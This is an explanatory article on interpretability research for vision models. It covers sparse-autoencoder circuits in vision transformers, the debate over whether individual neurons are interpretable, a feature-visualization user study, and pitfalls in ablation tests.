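A list of features doesn't show how the network combines them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) traced these combinations from the first layer to the last. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each image patch, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of three models: an ordinary vision transformer trained with labels, CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

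They then interpreted about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and corners, while later ones had features for objects and their parts. One feature in the middle of the ViT responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

The researchers call a small set of connected features that accounts for a prediction a circuit. To find one, they estimate how much an earlier feature $u$ affects the output through a later feature $d$:

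$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0)$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the chosen class minus the average logit of all classes, and $u_0$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose an eye feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. If raising it by 1 raises a cat-face feature by 0.5, and raising the cat-face feature by 1 raises the output by 0.8, the connection has an importance of 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6. The search starts with the most important features in the last layer, selects the features in the previous layer that affect them most, and continues back to the first layer.

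For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's circuit began with features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responded only to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape. A saliency map could have highlighted the same apple without showing that both properties contributed.

The importance of each connection is estimated from gradients, so Kim and colleagues checked the circuits by keeping only the circuit and measuring how much of the model's output remained. They averaged the results over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They ran the same test on circuits made of the model's original neurons and on random circuits.

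| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The opposite test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, is less informative. In the ViT, removing the selected features eliminated 99.6% of the output on the same scale, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%, so the 99.6% is much weaker evidence than it would seem without that comparison.

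The researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the patches, so a circuit doesn't show where in the image a feature was active. It also doesn't explain what the attention layers do.

### Suppressing graffiti in pictures of freight cars

Kim and colleagues used the circuits to correct shortcuts in seven ImageNet classes where earlier research had found them. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars, for instance, show graffiti. In the ViT's circuit for one such photograph, the "freight car" feature drew on three earlier features, which the researchers interpreted as graffiti, containers and wheels. They suppressed the graffiti feature and ran the model again.

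To measure the effect, they computed the AUC for distinguishing photographs of the class from photographs that showed only the misleading feature, such as graffiti without a freight car.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| With the misleading features suppressed | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The model ranked 9.6% of pairs (one real example and one misleading one) wrongly, down from 14.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. SpuFix, an earlier correction method, did slightly better, but it analyses all the training images of a class, whereas Kim and colleagues identified each feature from one photograph.

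The improvement is good evidence that the suppressed features carried some of the misleading information, because it occurred on exactly the images where that information would cause errors. General damage to the network would be unlikely to have this effect. But many errors remained, so other features may also carry information about the graffiti, or the model may use other misleading cues in those images.

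The same method could test whether a classifier relies on eyes. The tester would suppress the feature thought to represent eyes, then compare the classifier's performance on cats with open eyes and cats with closed eyes. A large drop only on the open-eyed cats would support that interpretation, while an equal drop on both would suggest that the feature represents something else.

### Do neurons need to be decomposed?

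Sparse autoencoders are useful if neurons respond to mixtures of features that make them too hard to interpret individually. Anthropic (2023) made this case for language models, arguing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The best-known example of a mixed neuron, however, is from a vision model. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early ImageNet network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

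Nick Cammarata, who helped find that evidence while at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread it. Cammarata says InceptionV1's late layers were hard to understand because of problems with its design, and that weak tools for examining neurons made those problems look worse. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

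Cammarata also reinterprets the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a single feature that people failed to recognise, a V shape common to both.

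The essay drew strong objections. According to the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. The figure of 99–100% depends on what Cammarata counts as easily interpretable, and a person looking at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can usually think of something they have in common. A V shape is a testable explanation, but someone would have to check whether the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

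Most of the newer measurements come from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could also tell passages that activate them from random text with 95% accuracy.

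Anthropic's own research programme has since produced evidence for studying individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, responds to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that using neurons to influence models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

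Larger models may still be hard to understand one neuron at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation made of that many neurons could be far too long to read, even if each neuron is understandable. The result doesn't show that any of them is mixed.

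For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues' results favour decomposition. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated autoencoder features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer, and circuits made of features reproduced far more of the output than circuits made of neurons. But these autoencoders were applied to the residual stream, while Shone and Dunlap studied neurons inside a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each position separately. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because mixing features everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, both sets of results could be correct.

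A third possibility is that some features need several dimensions. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast summary, describes work at Goodfire in which a vision model represents a rabbit in a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Switching off a single direction would then remove only part of the rabbit's representation.

A tester doesn't have to settle the dispute before examining a small cat-and-dog classifier. They can suppress the neuron that responds most to eyes, then the best autoencoder feature, and compare how specifically each suppression affects the classification of open-eyed cats.

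### Do pictures of a unit help people predict its behaviour?

Researchers usually name a unit by looking at photographs that activate it strongly or at synthetic images called feature visualizations. A program makes these images by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. Supporters argue that feature visualizations isolate what causes the activation. In photographs, by contrast, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a viewer can't easily tell which of the two a unit responds to.

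Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested this on InceptionV1, the main network in the neuron dispute. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and then two copies of a new photograph that activated it strongly. A square covered part of each copy, placed where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Fifty online workers took part in each condition, and the two lead researchers did the task as experts.

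| Reference images | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Choosing between the two copies at random would give 50% accuracy. The synthetic images raised the workers' accuracy by seven percentage points over no references at all, but ordinary photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, without considering the unit, gave 63% accuracy.

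Accuracy varied widely between units. People did well on one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but were close to guessing on many others. The low scores could mean that those units respond to a mix of features, as the superposition account suggests. They could also mean that each unit responds to a single feature that the pictures showed poorly, which would fit Cammarata's complaint about weak tools. Either way, someone who names a unit from such pictures shouldn't be confident of predicting what will happen when part of an image disappears.

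The experiment tested only one network and squares of one size, which may have been too large to separate an eye from the rest of a face.

### When switching something off misleads

When a tester suppresses one component, others may compensate. Suppose suppressing an eye unit lowers the "cat" logit from 8.0 to 7.0. This drop of 1.0 understates the eye unit's contribution if an ear unit in a later layer becomes more active when the eye signal disappears, raising the ear unit's contribution from 1.0 to 3.0. To check, the tester can suppress the eye unit again while holding the ear unit at its original activation. If the logit now falls to 5.0, the eye unit had contributed 3.0, and the ear unit had made up 2.0 of the loss in the first test.

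The drop of 1.0 measures how much the prediction depends on the eye unit when the rest of the network can respond, and the drop of 3.0 measures how much the unit was contributing before the intervention. A tester who reports only one should state which. Unlike in the masking tests, the image still contains the eyes, so the network could rely on another unit that detects them as well as on backup cues.

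Suppressing a feature may also put the network's activations out of distribution, as a grey square does to a photograph. Zero is not always a normal value for a unit. If an eye unit has an activation of 4 for closed eyes and 9 for open ones, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they have never received. Kim and colleagues instead replace a suppressed feature's activation with its median over the dataset.

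The tester can also copy the activation from a photograph of the same cat with its eyes closed. The combination may still be unusual, because the other units carry signals from open eyes. Another option is to lower the activation in small steps from 9 to 4 and watch the logit. A steady fall is easier to attribute to the eye signal than a sudden collapse below the normal range. As a further check, the tester can suppress random units by a similar amount.

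### Is it really an eye detector?

The name "eye detector" is a person's guess about what a unit responds to. A unit that is active on a cat's eyes might respond to eyes, faces, or any dark round spot on a lighter background. These usually occur together in photographs of animals, so the tester needs images that separate them. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Image | Unit's activation |
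|---|---|
| Cat's face with open eyes | 9.0 |
| The same face with closed eyes | 2.1 |
| The eyes alone on a plain background | 7.8 |
| The same face with dark buttons over the eyes | 8.4 |
| Dark buttons on a plain background | 7.5 |

This unit is better described as a detector of dark round spots than as an eye detector. It responds to eyes without a face and hardly responds to a face with its eyes closed (top three rows), but it responds almost as strongly to buttons (last two rows). The difference matters for a cat-and-dog classifier because a dog's nose is also a dark round spot, so suppressing the unit could change the classifier's response to noses as well as eyes.

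The tester should also include images that activate the unit only weakly, since a name based on the 50 strongest patches may not fit the weaker ones. If the unit responds more to eyes than to buttons, versions of the same image edited to show slit or round pupils can show whether it distinguishes the two shapes. The tester can then suppress the unit while the model processes new photographs of cats with open eyes, closed eyes and eyes hidden behind leaves. If the classifier uses the unit as evidence of eyes, suppressing it should lower the "cat" logit much more when the eyes are visible than when they are closed or hidden.
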